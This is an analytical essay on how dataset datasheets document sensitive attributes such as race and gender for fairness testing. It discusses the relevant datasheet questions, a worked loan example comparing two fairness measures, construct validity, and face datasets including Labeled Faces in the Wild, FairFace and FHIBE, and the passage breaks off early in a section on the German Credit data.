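# Datasheets for datasets and sensitive attributes: what documentation can and cannot reveal about fairness assumptions

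## What a datasheet asks about people, and what a fairness test needs to know

A datasheet is a document in which the makers of a dataset answer a standard set of questions about why they built it, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, what people should and should not use it for, how they distribute it and who maintains it. Timnit Gebru and six co-authors proposed the format in 2018 for machine learning, where programs learn their behavior from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A program trained this way is called a model, and it picks up much from its examples, including their gaps and prejudices.

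Employers, lenders and courts use such models to help make decisions about people, so it matters whether the models treat groups fairly. The law in many countries forbids discrimination based on characteristics such as race, sex, religion or disability, which are called protected attributes. To test a model for unfairness, an analyst usually needs a dataset column that stands for one of these characteristics and sorts people into groups. This column is called the sensitive attribute. If it stands for race, somebody chose the categories and recorded each person's race, and may later have merged small groups into "other". The test result depends on these steps, and a datasheet is an obvious place to document them.

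### Origins in electronics

The term "datasheet" comes from electronics, where every component, however simple, has a document listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) proposed that every dataset should have one too. It uses capacitors as an example. Engineers can treat all capacitors as one idealized mathematical object, but real capacitors depart from the ideal, and buyers need to know how, because a departure that is harmless in one circuit may ruin another. Datasets also end up inside larger systems, whose builders may know little about where the data came from.

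The comparison with electronic datasheets is weak in one respect, because no standard laboratory test can check a person's recorded race. Electronic datasheets rely on international standards that specify how to test a component, so another laboratory can repeat the test and check the number.

Gebru and colleagues' second comparison, with medicine, bears more directly on groups of people. Clinical trials that left out much of the population led to drugs that were more dangerous and less effective for people of some ages, sexes and races. In 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration promoted a plan to publish trial results by subpopulation. Breaking down a dataset by group is useful in a similar way, because readers can see who is missing.

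"Datasheets for Datasets" is written for two main audiences, dataset creators and dataset consumers, who download the data and train or test models on it. The questions are meant to make creators think about their assumptions and the harm their data might do, ideally early enough to change course, which is why the paper opposes automating the writing. The answers should give consumers enough information to choose a suitable dataset and avoid misusing it. Policy makers, consumer advocates and the people whose data the dataset contains may also benefit.

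A first draft of "Datasheets for Datasets" went online on March 23, 2018. Over roughly two years, the authors revised the questions, testing them by writing datasheets for two well-known datasets made by other people, one of face photographs and one of film reviews. They also gave the questions to product teams at two large American technology companies to see where the questions failed. They reworded questions that invited a bare yes or no and added a group of questions on uses. They also split up a group on "Legal and Ethical Considerations", because product teams were more likely to answer those questions at the relevant stage of their work. Another draft followed in January 2020, and the magazine *Communications of the ACM* published the proposal as an article in December 2021.

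The 2021 article has 57 numbered questions, seven of which are "Any other comments?". The questions fall into seven groups that follow the life of a dataset: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing (which includes cleaning and labeling), uses, distribution and maintenance. None is compulsory. Microsoft offers the questions as a fill-in template, also called *Datasheets for Datasets*. In it, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues describe the questions as a starting point that dataset creators will probably need to add to, revise or cut.

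### The questions that bear on sensitive attributes

Only a handful of the 57 questions relate to race, sex or age. They are discussed below one at a time, by their numbers in the 2021 article.

Question 17 in "Datasheets for Datasets" is the most direct. It asks whether the dataset identifies any subpopulations, for example by age or gender, how it identifies them, and how the data divides among them. A good answer includes the size of each group, because an error rate computed on thirty people is too imprecise to be much use.

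Question 19 asks about data that "might be considered sensitive in any way", with examples including racial or ethnic origin, sexual orientation, religious belief, political opinion, union membership, health, finances, biometric data and criminal history. It reads more as a privacy question than a fairness question. Some of the questions in this group were designed to bring out facts relevant to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and the examples fit that purpose. They don't include sex and age, two of the most common columns in fairness tests. A dataset's creator who reads the examples as a complete list could answer "no" to question 19 even if the dataset has a sex column, and readers would have to learn about the column from the answer to question 17.

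Question 21 is whether the creators observed the data directly, the people concerned reported it, or someone inferred it from other data, as when a model guesses a person's age. For a sensitive attribute, this may be the most valuable question in the datasheet, because the race people report for themselves and the race a stranger guesses from a photograph are different information. But the question covers "the data associated with each instance" as a whole, so a creator can answer it in one sentence for forty columns, even if people reported their own age and a contractor guessed their race. Creators are also asked about verification only for reported or inferred data, so one who believes race is simply visible in a photograph may classify it as directly observed and feel no duty to check it. Question 22, on how the creators validated their collection procedures in general, closes part of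 this gap.

"Datasheets for Datasets" asks in question 24 who took part in the collection, such as students, crowdworkers or contractors, and how much the dataset's creators paid them. The answer describes some of their working conditions, but it need not include where they lived, what instructions they received or which groups they belonged to, all of which could affect how they judge someone else's ethnicity.

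Question 33 covers processing, such as sorting values into buckets, removing records and handling missing values. Each of these can change a sensitive attribute. For example, a creator may turn exact ages into "under 25" and "25 and over", or drop everyone who left the race box empty. In question 34, "Datasheets for Datasets" asks whether the creators kept the raw data. If they did, someone else can recover the exact ages.

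"Datasheets for Datasets" asks about future uses in questions 40 and 41: whether anything about the data or its collection could lead to unfair treatment of individuals or groups, what a user could do about it, and whether there are tasks the dataset should not be used for. This is the only part of the datasheet that mentions unfairness by name, and it requires the creator to speculate about how other people will use the data.

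None of these questions is about why the creators chose their categories. A creator can answer every one fully and honestly, reporting that the dataset has four racial groups, that trained staff assigned them, and what percentage each group makes up, without explaining why there are four groups and not seven. Yet question 10 calls for an explanation of why information is missing, and question 12 for the rationale behind the recommended division into training and test data. The categories used to sort people seem to deserve at least as much explanation. *Datasheets for Datasets* lists reflection on "underlying assumptions" among its aims but has no question dedicated to it, though a creator can volunteer the reasons under "Any other comments?"

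### Two fairness measures on one table

A small calculation gives an idea of how much all this matters to a fairness test. A group fairness measure is a number that compares a model's decisions or errors between groups. There are many such measures, and this calculation uses two common ones.

Suppose a lender has records of 200 past borrowers, including whether each one repaid, and runs a new model on them to see whom it would approve. The records cover only people who received loans, because the lender can't find out whether someone it turned away would have repaid. D is the model's decision, with D = 1 for approval. Y is the outcome label, with Y = 1 for a borrower who repaid. S is the sensitive attribute, which is either A or B. P(D = 1 | S = A) is the share of people in group A whom the model approves.

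The demographic parity difference is the gap in approval rates:

P(D = 1 | S = A) − P(D = 1 | S = B)

The equal opportunity difference is the gap in approval rates among those who repaid:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, S = A) − P(D = 1 | Y = 1, S = B)

The lender's counts are as follows, with the last column marking where each count relies on the sensitive attribute or the outcome label.

| Count | Group A | Group B | Relies on |
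|---|---|---|---|
| All borrowers | 100 | 100 | sensitive attribute |
| Borrowers the model approves | 60 | 40 | sensitive attribute |
| Borrowers who repaid | 60 | 40 | sensitive attribute and outcome label |
| Borrowers who repaid and whom the model approves | 48 | 32 | sensitive attribute and outcome label |

The demographic parity difference is 60/100 − 40/100 = 0.20. Calculating it requires the sensitive attribute but not the outcome label. The equal opportunity difference is 48/60 − 32/40 = 0.80 − 0.80 = 0, and calculating it requires both. The same model on the same records therefore has a gap of 20 percentage points by one measure and no gap by the other.

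The equal opportunity difference depends on how the lender defines the outcome label. Suppose the lender had counted anyone more than a month late as having failed to repay, and ten people in group B whom the model rejects paid in full but that late. If the lender counts them as having repaid, group B has 50 good borrowers, and the model approves 32 of them, or 64%. The equal opportunity difference rises from 0 to 0.16, while the demographic parity difference stays at 0.20.

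Now suppose the outcome label is left as it was but the sensitive attribute changes. The model's decisions stay the same, as in the earlier variations. A clerk entered ten people in group A who would put themselves in group B, and all ten repaid but are among those the model rejects. Moving them gives approval rates of 60/90 and 40/110, a demographic parity difference of about 0.30. Among those who repaid, the rates become 48/50 and 32/50, an equal opportunity difference of 0.32. This case is contrived, because moving these ten people increases both differences as much as possible. Moving ten people drawn at random from group A would on average lower the demographic parity difference to about 0.18 and leave the equal opportunity difference at zero. An analyst who has only the finished table cannot tell which case is real.

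### Constructs and their stand-ins

Social scientists have a vocabulary for this problem, which *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) brought to computer science. A construct is something one wants to measure but cannot observe directly, such as creditworthiness or racial identity. An operationalization is the observable stand-in chosen for it. Construct validity is the degree to which the stand-in measures what it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms described in the fairness literature come from a mismatch between a construct and its stand-in, and that computer scientists miss the mismatch because they tend to treat the two as the same thing.

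One of their cases comes from American health care. Some health systems use models to select patients for programs that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. The construct of interest is need, because the designers assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Since need is harder to observe than spending, many of these models operationalize need as cost and predict a patient's future costs from past ones. But a patient's costs depend on both how ill the patient is and how easily they can get care. A very ill patient who seldom gets to see a doctor will have low costs and therefore appear healthy.

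Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of construct validity, and this case shows why it helps to have several. Cost probably passes the simplest test, face validity, which is whether the measurements look plausible, since sick people do cost more. It does worse on content validity, which is whether the measure captures the whole construct and nothing else, because cost also reflects access to care. Evidence on discriminant validity, which is whether the measurements accidentally capture another construct, comes from an analysis of one such model by the health researcher Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues. Only 18% of the patients the model selected were Black, although the poorer average health of Black Americans might lead one to expect the opposite pattern. The same researchers found that Black and white patients with similar future costs were not in similar health, which bears on predictive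 validity, or whether the measurements line up with related facts that the model did not use. Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the measurements, and here Black patients lost out on care.

The other two aspects are convergent validity (agreement with measures that researchers already trust) and hypothesis validity (whether the measurements support substantive hypotheses about the construct). Jacobs and Wallach treat all seven as matters of degree, so researchers have to argue for each one and cannot simply check it off.

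In question 9 of a datasheet, the dataset's creators must describe the label attached to each record, if there is one. For the cost column, "total cost of care in the following year" would be a complete and accurate answer. A reader who knows American health care might see at once the trouble with using this cost to measure illness, but other readers would probably use it that way.

The sensitive attribute is also a measurement. Jacobs and Wallach describe race and gender as essentially contested constructs, meaning that people understand them in different and sometimes conflicting ways, which vary between cultures and over time. They write that people should ideally report their own race and gender. When self-reports are missing and an analyst infers these attributes from other data, Jacobs and Wallach expect harm even if the analyst is careful and means well. This is stricter than question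 21, under which an inferred attribute is acceptable if the creators disclose it and say whether they checked it.

Jacobs and Wallach extend the argument to fairness itself. When two groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, a risk score cannot in general both have equal error rates across the groups and mean the same thing for a member of either group. Mathematics can establish this conflict, but not which property one ought to give up. Jacobs and Wallach regard that as a disagreement about values, though researchers often present it as a technical one, and they object that formulas hide it from the people the model affects. This seems right, and it applies to the lender as well. Recounting the 200 borrowers could not establish whether a gap in approvals is wrong when repayment rates differ by the same amount.

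### Four kinds of fairness assumption

A fairness assumption is a choice on which a fairness result depends. In a follow-up paper, *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, Jacobs (2021) states that assumptions are decisions and that these decisions reflect values. Fairness assumptions can be grouped by subject into four kinds.

- Which groups count. The lender compared A with B. Had the lender split each group by sex, or divided B in two, there would have been other gaps to find. A datasheet lists the groups, in answer to question 17, without the reasons for them.
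- How someone recorded who belongs to which group. The creators may have asked people, looked at them, or guessed from a name. Questions 17, 21, 24 and 33 all bear on this, and no other kind of assumption gets as much attention in a datasheet.
- What the outcome stands for. Jacobs gives the example of a hiring tool that takes past salary as a measure of an employee's quality, and so carries existing pay gaps between men and women, and between races, into its idea of a good employee. Question 9 yields a description of the label. Whether the label deserves its name is left to the reader.
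- Which gap is unacceptable. Somebody has to pick the measure, and somebody has to decide whether 0.05 is tolerable and 0.20 is not. No question covers this, though questions 40 and 41 come near it.

A datasheet can't reasonably be expected to fill all of these gaps. Whoever tests a model normally chooses the measure and threshold, perhaps years later and for a purpose the dataset's creators never imagined, so the creators could hardly document that choice. But in many datasets the creators chose the categories themselves, and they are best placed to explain why.

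### The limits that the authors stated

In the January 2020 draft of "Datasheets for Datasets", Gebru and colleagues wrote that a datasheet does not verify or prove what a dataset contains. They added that it does not demonstrate construct validity either, although it may hold enough information to "highlight a lack of construct validity". A reader of a datasheet may therefore spot a bad stand-in, such as the cost of care, but cannot infer from a well-written datasheet that the stand-in is a good one.

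The 2021 article drops this warning from its passage on objectives. The authors may have cut it for length, since the article also lacks the long comparison with electronics and medicine, and nothing in the revised questions suggests that they had changed their minds. The omission is still unfortunate, because someone who knows only the published article will miss the clearest statement of what a datasheet does not establish about a column called "race" or "creditworthy".

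Both versions of "Datasheets for Datasets" also say that datasheets are not a complete solution to bias, partly because creators cannot foresee every use, and partly because finding bias often requires additional labels with demographic information about individuals. Creators may not have those labels, in part because of those individuals' privacy. If a lender has never recorded race, the dataset's creators can truthfully answer "no" to question 17, and nobody can calculate either of the two measures above by race. Such labels can also be added later. In the example datasheet for the face photographs, the figures on race and gender are based on crowd workers' judgments in a later study.

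"Datasheets for Datasets" also warns that creators may need help from anthropologists and other specialists when a dataset concerns people, and that a datasheet always takes time, which organizations will have to allow for. It tells creators to skip questions that do not apply and, if they cannot answer all the rest, to answer as many as they can. This is sensible advice for getting datasheets written, but it means that a reader who finds no entry for question 21 cannot tell whether the creators thought it irrelevant, did not know the answer or preferred not to give it.

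The last limit came from legal advice. Earlier versions contained questions about whether a dataset complied with regulations. On the advice of a team of lawyers who reviewed them, the authors replaced these with factual questions that gather information relevant to compliance without requiring the creators to make a legal judgment. For example, a creator records whether people consented to the collection of their data, and in what words, but does not have to declare that the consent was legally sufficient. The change probably makes answers franker, since few companies would let an engineer admit to breaking the law in a document meant for distribution. However, a bank that learns from a datasheet that a dataset records religion, and how the creators obtained it, must still find out for itself whether it may use that column in loan decisions.

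## Face datasets: race and gender assigned by looking, and by asking

The appendix to the January 2020 draft of "Datasheets for Datasets" contains a complete datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photographs. Gebru and colleagues wrote the answers, and they chose this dataset partly because its creators had documented it well. This datasheet should therefore be among the best able to explain where race labels come from.

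In 2007, four researchers, most of them at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, released Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people for testing whether a program can tell if two photographs show the same person. They took the pictures from online news articles, used software to find the faces, and got people's names from the captions. They did not record anyone's race, gender or age. Singh, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) report in *Anatomizing Bias in Facial Analysis* that most face recognition datasets collected outside the studio lack such labels.

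### The datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild

To answer question 17, on subpopulations, Gebru and colleagues therefore relied on a 2014 paper by Hu Han and Anil Jain of Michigan State University. Han and Jain had each image labeled with an age, a gender and a race by three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. By these labels, 77.5% of the people are male and 22.5% female, and 83.5% are White, 8.47% Black and 8.03% Asian.

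A reader planning a fairness test learns here that the dataset is so unbalanced that a program could fail on every Black face and still succeed on more than 90% of faces. The reader also learns that the labels, described as "perceived gender and race", record how people look to strangers.

But Gebru and colleagues give no reason for using three races. The three percentages add up to 100, which leaves no share for people of mixed race or people the workers couldn't place. Elsewhere in the datasheet, they mention a person whose captions gave only the name "Abdullah", but a reader can't tell which of the three groups would include someone from the Middle East. They also don't report how often the three workers disagreed or how Han and Jain settled the disagreements.

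The datasheet also doesn't record how the people in the photographs would describe themselves. Someone could have found this out for at least some of them, since every photograph comes with a name, and some names, such as Madonna and Hu Jintao, belong to public figures whose backgrounds are well known.

The answer to question 21, on whether the data was observed, reported or inferred, covers only the names, which an operator took from the captions. It omits the race labels, although crowd workers inferred all of them. The answer to question 24 mentions these workers again, but not their pay, location or instructions.

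Question 19, on sensitive data, lists racial origin and biometric data as examples. Gebru and colleagues reply only that the dataset contains nothing confidential, because all of it came from news stories. They may have been thinking of the 2007 files, which have no race labels. But anyone can see the faces, crowd workers assigned race by looking at them, and the next page of the same datasheet gives the percentages by race.

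They answer the question about unfair treatment in much the same way, seeing minimal risk of harm because the data was already public. Their best material on fairness is at the end, under "Any other comments?", where they warn that the face-finding software may make systematic errors by race, gender or age, and that newspapers may cover some groups more than others.

The datasheet also contains some errors. The text lists the age bands as 0–10, 21–40, 41–60 and over 60, omitting ages 11 to 20, while the youngest band in the table is 0–20. The number of people is 5,749 in one answer and 5,649 in a table. The first figure must be right, because it equals the 1,680 people with several photographs plus the 4,069 with only one.

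A less obvious error could affect a fairness test. The text describes the percentages as a distribution of images, but the table describes them as percentages of people, so 8.47% could mean either about 1,120 photographs or about 490 people. These errors are small, but the people who knew the format best made them, and the format has no check that would catch them.

The 2021 article includes only the other worked example, for the film reviews, which have no race or gender labels. A dataset creator who wants to see how someone else answered these questions about a sensitive attribute has to find the older draft.

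Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, attribute a "documentation debt" in fairness research to poor documentation of individual datasets and to existing information not reaching the people who could use it. As an example of the second cause, they cite a 2020 paper that presented its face datasets as only the second resource of their kind with race labels. At least four others already existed, including Labeled Faces in the Wild with Han and Jain's labels.

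### How often creators explain their categories

Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020), in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, examined how the creators of face datasets document race and gender. They identified 92 image datasets through 277 facial analysis research papers from 2014 to 2019, then read the datasets' papers, websites and other documents. Of these datasets, 34 had no information about race or gender, 25 had only overall percentages, and 33 had a label on every image.

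For the 33 datasets with a label on every image, Scheuerman and colleagues checked whether the creators described how they assigned the labels and whether they gave a source for their categories. The standard was lenient, since a statement that crowd workers had looked at the photographs would count as a description, and a claim to relevant expertise would count as a source.

| | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
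| Datasets with a label on every image | 15 | 33 |
| Creators described how they assigned the labels | 6 | 4 |
| Creators also gave a source for the categories | 3 | 2 |

Creators explained gender even less often than race, probably because they thought it needed no explanation. Almost all of them used two categories, male and female. Scheuerman and colleagues found that creators documented lighting, image quality and camera angles at length, so they were not reluctant to write documentation in general.

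The race categories differ so much between datasets that a reader needs an explanation. One dataset sorts people into "Caucasian" and "Moroccan". Another uses White, Black, Asian and Indian, and its two gender labels are "male" and "attractive woman". Three datasets have a category called "other".

MORPH, a dataset of photographs from public records, shows how much even a short explanation can help. Its creators found 33 people whose race differed between records, and documented how they labeled them. They gave some people the race that appeared on at least half of their images. For others, the team looked at the photographs and chose a race if its members widely agreed. They labeled the rest, including some people of mixed race, "Other". Readers therefore know that "Other" in MORPH includes people whose race the team could not determine, and can leave that category out of a comparison between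 groups.

The paper introducing the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a dataset of photographs of members of parliament, also explains its choice of categories. It uses skin type because it considers racial labels too unstable. Three annotators proposed the skin type labels, and a dermatologist made the final decision. The paper keeps two gender categories because the commercial systems it tested used two. A reader can disagree with that reason, or decide that it does not apply to another use of the data.

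The survey suggests what creators leave out when nobody asks, but it doesn't test datasheets, since many of the 92 datasets are older than the 2018 proposal and one dates from 1993. Scheuerman and colleagues recommend that creators explain which categories they included or excluded, state whether labels came from the people pictured or from their appearance, and publish any guidelines, such as which features led an annotator to choose "woman". They would also like to know more about the annotators, but don't want to force anyone to disclose a marginalized identity.

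Datasheets cover only part of this list. *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021) similarly criticizes datasheets and two related formats for generally giving creators no guidance on stating the values that shaped a dataset. The choice of racial categories seems clearly to reflect such values.

Researchers keep using these columns. In their survey of fairness papers from 2014 to mid-2021, Fabris and colleagues counted 16 that used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues used it in *FAIRSPLIT* (October 2026) to test a new method for fair classification. The task is to predict whether a person is smiling, and the sensitive attribute is gender. Their method can handle more than two groups, but the gender column has only two values, female and male.

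### How consistently datasets assign race

Even if every creator reported their categories, the same category might mean different things in different datasets. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (Khan and Fu, 2021) examined this possibility in four face datasets that researchers use to measure fairness: FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW. All four use roughly the same categories, which Khan and Fu reduced to White, Black, Asian and South Asian.

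They trained one classifier (a model that assigns categories) on 80% of each dataset to reproduce that dataset's labels, and used the remaining 20% to check how well it had learned. Then they ran all four classifiers on the same faces and compared the labels.

The classifier trained on BFW matched 90.3% of the labels on BFW faces left out of its training, but only 64.1% of the labels in FairFace. The one trained on FairFace matched 85.7% on its own dataset and between 77.9% and 87.0% on the others. The datasets' labels overlap considerably, but a substantial minority of faces would be assigned to a different group in another dataset.

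To measure agreement among all four classifiers, Khan and Fu used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. With four equally common categories, chance agreement is 0.25, so an observed agreement of 0.80 gives a kappa of 0.55/0.75, or about 0.73. Khan and Fu mostly compare kappas with one another and warn that the absolute values are hard to interpret.

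Averaged over the four datasets, kappa was 0.78 for faces labeled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.645 for South Asian and 0.615 for White. The lowest value in any dataset was 0.44, for the White faces in FairFace.

This could mean that the annotators followed different rules, or only that the datasets contain different faces. To find out, Khan and Fu split each dataset into three parts and trained a classifier on each part. Although these classifiers had only a third of the data, those from the same dataset agreed with each other slightly more, on average, than those from different datasets. On FairFace faces, for instance, average kappa was 0.596 within datasets and 0.549 between them. Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets follow conflicting rules. This is plausible, but the differences are small, and LAOFIW was an exception. Photographs in one dataset also tend to come from the same kind of source,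 which could make its classifiers agree for reasons unrelated to ideas about race.

Khan and Fu's stronger result is that the classifiers' disagreements were concentrated on particular people. They could check this because BFW and RFW have several photographs of many people. The classifiers agreed about some people in nearly every photograph and repeatedly disagreed about others. As with the lender's borrowers, errors that fall on particular people can change the gap in a group fairness measure much more than random errors do.

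Khan and Fu also collected photographs of eight ethnic groups. Kappa was 0.96 for Koreans, 0.94 for Icelanders and 0.89 for Gambians, but 0.58 for Ethiopians, 0.49 for Sardinians, 0.47 for Filipinos and 0.35 for the Baloch, who live in the west of South Asia. Each group had only 27 to 49 faces, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the range is very wide.

They suspect that the high agreement on Black faces reflects a narrow stereotype shared by all four datasets, which would explain why the classifiers did much worse on Ethiopians. If so, agreement is a poor guide to whether a label is valid, because datasets can agree when they all leave out the same people.

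These results concern agreement between classifiers, and human annotators could behave differently. But the research Khan and Fu cite suggests that people's classifications also vary. How observers classify someone's race depends partly on their own racial identity, and they agree less about faces that are neither White nor Black. They also use cues such as a person's apparent level of education.

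The four datasets' creators could all truthfully answer question 17 with almost the same list of races. A reader comparing the answers would reasonably but wrongly assume that an error rate for South Asian faces in one dataset should hold in another.

### Asking the people in the photographs

An obvious remedy is to ask people their race and gender. The table compares two datasets that rely on annotators to label race with two whose creators asked participants about at least some of their own attributes.

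| Dataset | Size | Groups | Who assigned them | Consent from the people pictured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled Faces in the Wild (2007) | 13,233 photographs | 3 races, 2 genders, age bands | crowd workers | no |
| FairFace (2021) | about 108,000 photographs | 7 races | annotators | no |
| Casual Conversations (2021) | about 45,000 videos | age, gender, 6 skin types | participants for age and gender, annotators for skin type | yes |
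| FHIBE (2025) | 10,318 photographs | ancestry, pronouns, age, nationality, skin tone | participants | yes, and they can withdraw it |

FairFace is an attempt to fix the imbalance of earlier datasets. *Measuring Hidden Bias within Face Recognition via Racial Phenotypes* (Yucer, Tektas and colleagues, 2021) lists its seven races as Black, East Asian, Indian, Latino, Middle Eastern, Southeast Asian and White, and its sources as Flickr, Twitter, newspapers and the web. FairFace's creators gave reasons for their categories, which Khan and Fu trace partly to the US census and partly to how easily one can tell the groups apart by eye.

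The second reason means that a group whose members are hard to recognize was less likely to get its own category. Seven categories solve some problems that three create. For example, annotators no longer have to label someone from the Middle East as White, Black or Asian. But they still have to choose one race for each person, and nobody asked the people in the photographs how they identify.

For Casual Conversations, Meta paid people to appear in videos and asked them to give their own age and gender. The dataset has no race column, but annotators assigned each person one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, a scale that dermatologists use and that runs from very light to very dark. An answer to question 21 that gave only one method would therefore be wrong about either gender or skin type.

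Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, or FHIBE, relies much more heavily on self-report. It has photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries or regions, according to Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly*. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) contrasts it with image collections that developers scraped from the internet without consent or payment. FHIBE is only for testing models and reducing bias, and its terms forbid training models for any other purpose.

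The dataset has a good datasheet. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) answers question 21 column by column, so a reader can see whether ancestry, pronouns or head pose came from the participant, an annotator or the camera. It also describes the consent form, what participants learned about the risks, and the withdrawal process, in which Sony AI releases a new version without the person's images and tells everyone who downloaded the old one to delete it.

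FHIBE's creators also report that 296 annotators and 184 quality checkers worked on the project, and that the dataset includes the ages, pronouns and ancestry that annotators disclosed. This is close to what Scheuerman and colleagues had recommended, perhaps because Scheuerman is one of FHIBE's creators.

Such care is expensive. Hutiri and Hoag put the cost of the images at about $308,500 and fixed costs at another $450,000. Together that is roughly $380 per person, not counting the work of 25 Sony AI staff. FHIBE has less than a tenth as many photographs as FairFace, though its photographs show bodies as well as faces. Its creators planned for 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, an average of about 40 people each. A fairness test on a single group will therefore often be imprecise, even though most people appear in several photographs.

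### The list of options

Self-report removes the fairness assumption that a stranger can see what group a person belongs to. It still relies on the assumption that the form offers suitable categories, because participants can only choose from the answers listed.

The supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) lists the options for ancestry. Participants had to choose one or more world regions, such as Africa or Asia, and could add a subregion, such as Northern Africa or Western Africa. Allowing several choices represents people of mixed ancestry better than a single label would. But because subregions were optional, people with Egyptian ancestry and people with Nigerian ancestry may both be recorded only as "Africa". If a model fails on 2% of the first group's photographs and 10% of the second's, and the groups are equally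 large, the error rate for "Africa" is 6%, which is not accurate for either group.

Ancestry is also a different construct from race. Asking where a person's ancestors lived avoids the disputes over racial categories, but it does not reveal whether that person considers themselves Black. Hutiri and Hoag do not defend the choice in the datasheet, but they refer readers to the main FHIBE paper and a 2023 paper on responsible data collection for the reasoning behind the groups. This is better than giving no explanation, and it takes only one sentence, which suggests that other dataset creators could do the same.

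The participants were not a random sample of each group either. They had to get two out of three questions right on an English test, and residents of mainland China, of countries under US sanctions, and of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington could not take part. So everyone in the "Asia" group knows some English, and none of them live in mainland China. Readers can work this out from the datasheet, but not from a chart of the groups by ancestry.

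No one can check self-reported answers. Hutiri and Hoag acknowledge that attributes such as age and pronouns are "taken at face value". They add that participants could limit their risk by choosing categories acceptable in their circumstances, since publishing pronouns next to a photograph may be dangerous in some countries. This policy is humane, but some answers may record what a person felt safe saying, and the resulting error would be greatest where discrimination is worst.

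Some of the self-reported labels may include other people's judgments. Participants described both their natural and their apparent skin tone, and quality checkers who disagreed with the apparent skin tone could add their own label. An analyst who compares error rates by apparent skin tone should find out who assigned each label.

The datasheet also has slips, despite five more years of experience with the format. In one answer, Hutiri and Hoag list pronouns among the things participants reported. In another, they list gender identity and biological sex but not pronouns. Knowing a person's answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others, and a reader can't be sure which ones Sony AI asked. Hutiri and Hoag also write that no information is missing from any record, although participants could answer "Prefer not to say" on pronouns and subregion of ancestry. Whether a refusal counts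 as missing data is debatable, but an analyst would want to know how many people refused, and in which groups.

### When a stranger's view is the right measure

For some questions, an annotator's guess may be a better measure of race than self-report. Khan and Fu cite an argument by Alex Hanna and colleagues that researchers can't simply abandon racial categories, because people are affected by the race that others believe them to be. For example, a landlord may turn away a tenant for looking Black without knowing how the tenant identifies. If a model learns from that landlord's decisions, perceived race is closer to the cause of the harm than self-reported race is.

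Yucer and colleagues cite research showing that people with a more stereotypical appearance for their race suffer worse outcomes than other members of the same race. A column of self-reported race can't record this difference in appearance, since everyone in the group has the same value.

Face recognition is a special case because the model has only the image. Yucer and colleagues labeled visible features instead of race: skin type, eyelid type, nose shape, lip shape, hair type and hair color. They tested how often a model could tell whether two photographs showed the same person, comparing only people who shared a feature. With unbalanced training data, the model was right 97.0% of the time for people with blond hair and 88.3% for people with monolid eyes, which lack a crease in the upper eyelid. Training on equal numbers from four racial groups narrowed the spread somewhat, but accuracy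 for monolid eyes rose only to 89.7%.

This gives a developer a more specific place to look than the label "Asian" does. But one annotator labeled all 11,654 people, spending 10 to 20 seconds on each, so agreement between annotators can't be measured. Sorting people by facial features also has an ugly history. Scheuerman and colleagues note that skull measurements helped define the groups in the Rwandan genocide, and they ask dataset creators who rely on visible differences to explain why.

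Labeling gender by appearance can hide the errors that a test should find. Suppose a model guesses gender from photographs of 1,000 people, and annotators misjudge 20 of them. If the model relies on the same cues as the annotators and makes the same mistakes, its measured accuracy will be 100%, even though it is wrong about those 20 people according to what they say themselves. Earlier work cited by Scheuerman and colleagues found that commercial systems do classify transgender people less accurately, which labels from annotators who made the same mistakes could not have revealed.

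Whether perceived or self-reported labels are the right measure therefore depends on how the harm comes about, which a dataset's creators can't know for every future use. They can at least avoid calling both measures "race" or "gender". If they use perceived labels, they should also report who assigned them. A crowd worker glancing at a news photograph may not classify people as a police officer or a landlord would, and the harm comes from how the officer or landlord perceives them.

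Ideally a dataset would include both kinds of label, so that researchers could see where they differ and whether a model's errors follow one or the other. FHIBE comes close with its two skin-tone labels, but it doesn't record the race that strangers would assign. Its terms let researchers add annotations but forbid them to infer participants' gender, race or ethnicity. The ban protects people who agreed to put their faces online for a particular purpose, but it would probably also stop researchers from asking annotators what race they see.

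## German Credit: a sex column that the documentation got wrong

Nobody can tell the sex of almost a third of the borrowers in German Credit, a set of loan records that fairness researchers have used for years. The bank should have had less trouble recording sex than crowd workers looking at news photographs, since bank staff meet their customers. The documentation published with the data in 1994 nevertheless gave a sex for every borrower.

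### A thousand loans from the 1970s

German Credit covers 1,000 people who borrowed from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975. Twenty columns describe the borrower and the loan, such as the borrower's age, savings and housing and the purpose of the loan. A loan is labelled "good" if the borrower kept to the contract and "bad" otherwise. According to Fabris and colleagues, "bad" could mean anything from a late payment to a default. There are 700 good loans and 300 bad ones.

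These borrowers aren't typical of the people who wanted a loan, because the bank's clerks had already turned some applicants away. They aren't typical of the bank's customers either, because whoever drew the sample included a far higher share of bad loans than the bank really had, so that a model would have enough of them to learn from.

Walter Häußler used the data for a doctoral thesis in the late 1970s. Fabris and colleagues think the bank was probably Hypo Bank, where Häußler worked. The records later reached Hans Hofmann, a professor at the University of Hamburg, and in November 1994 they were added to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a free collection of datasets at the University of California, Irvine.

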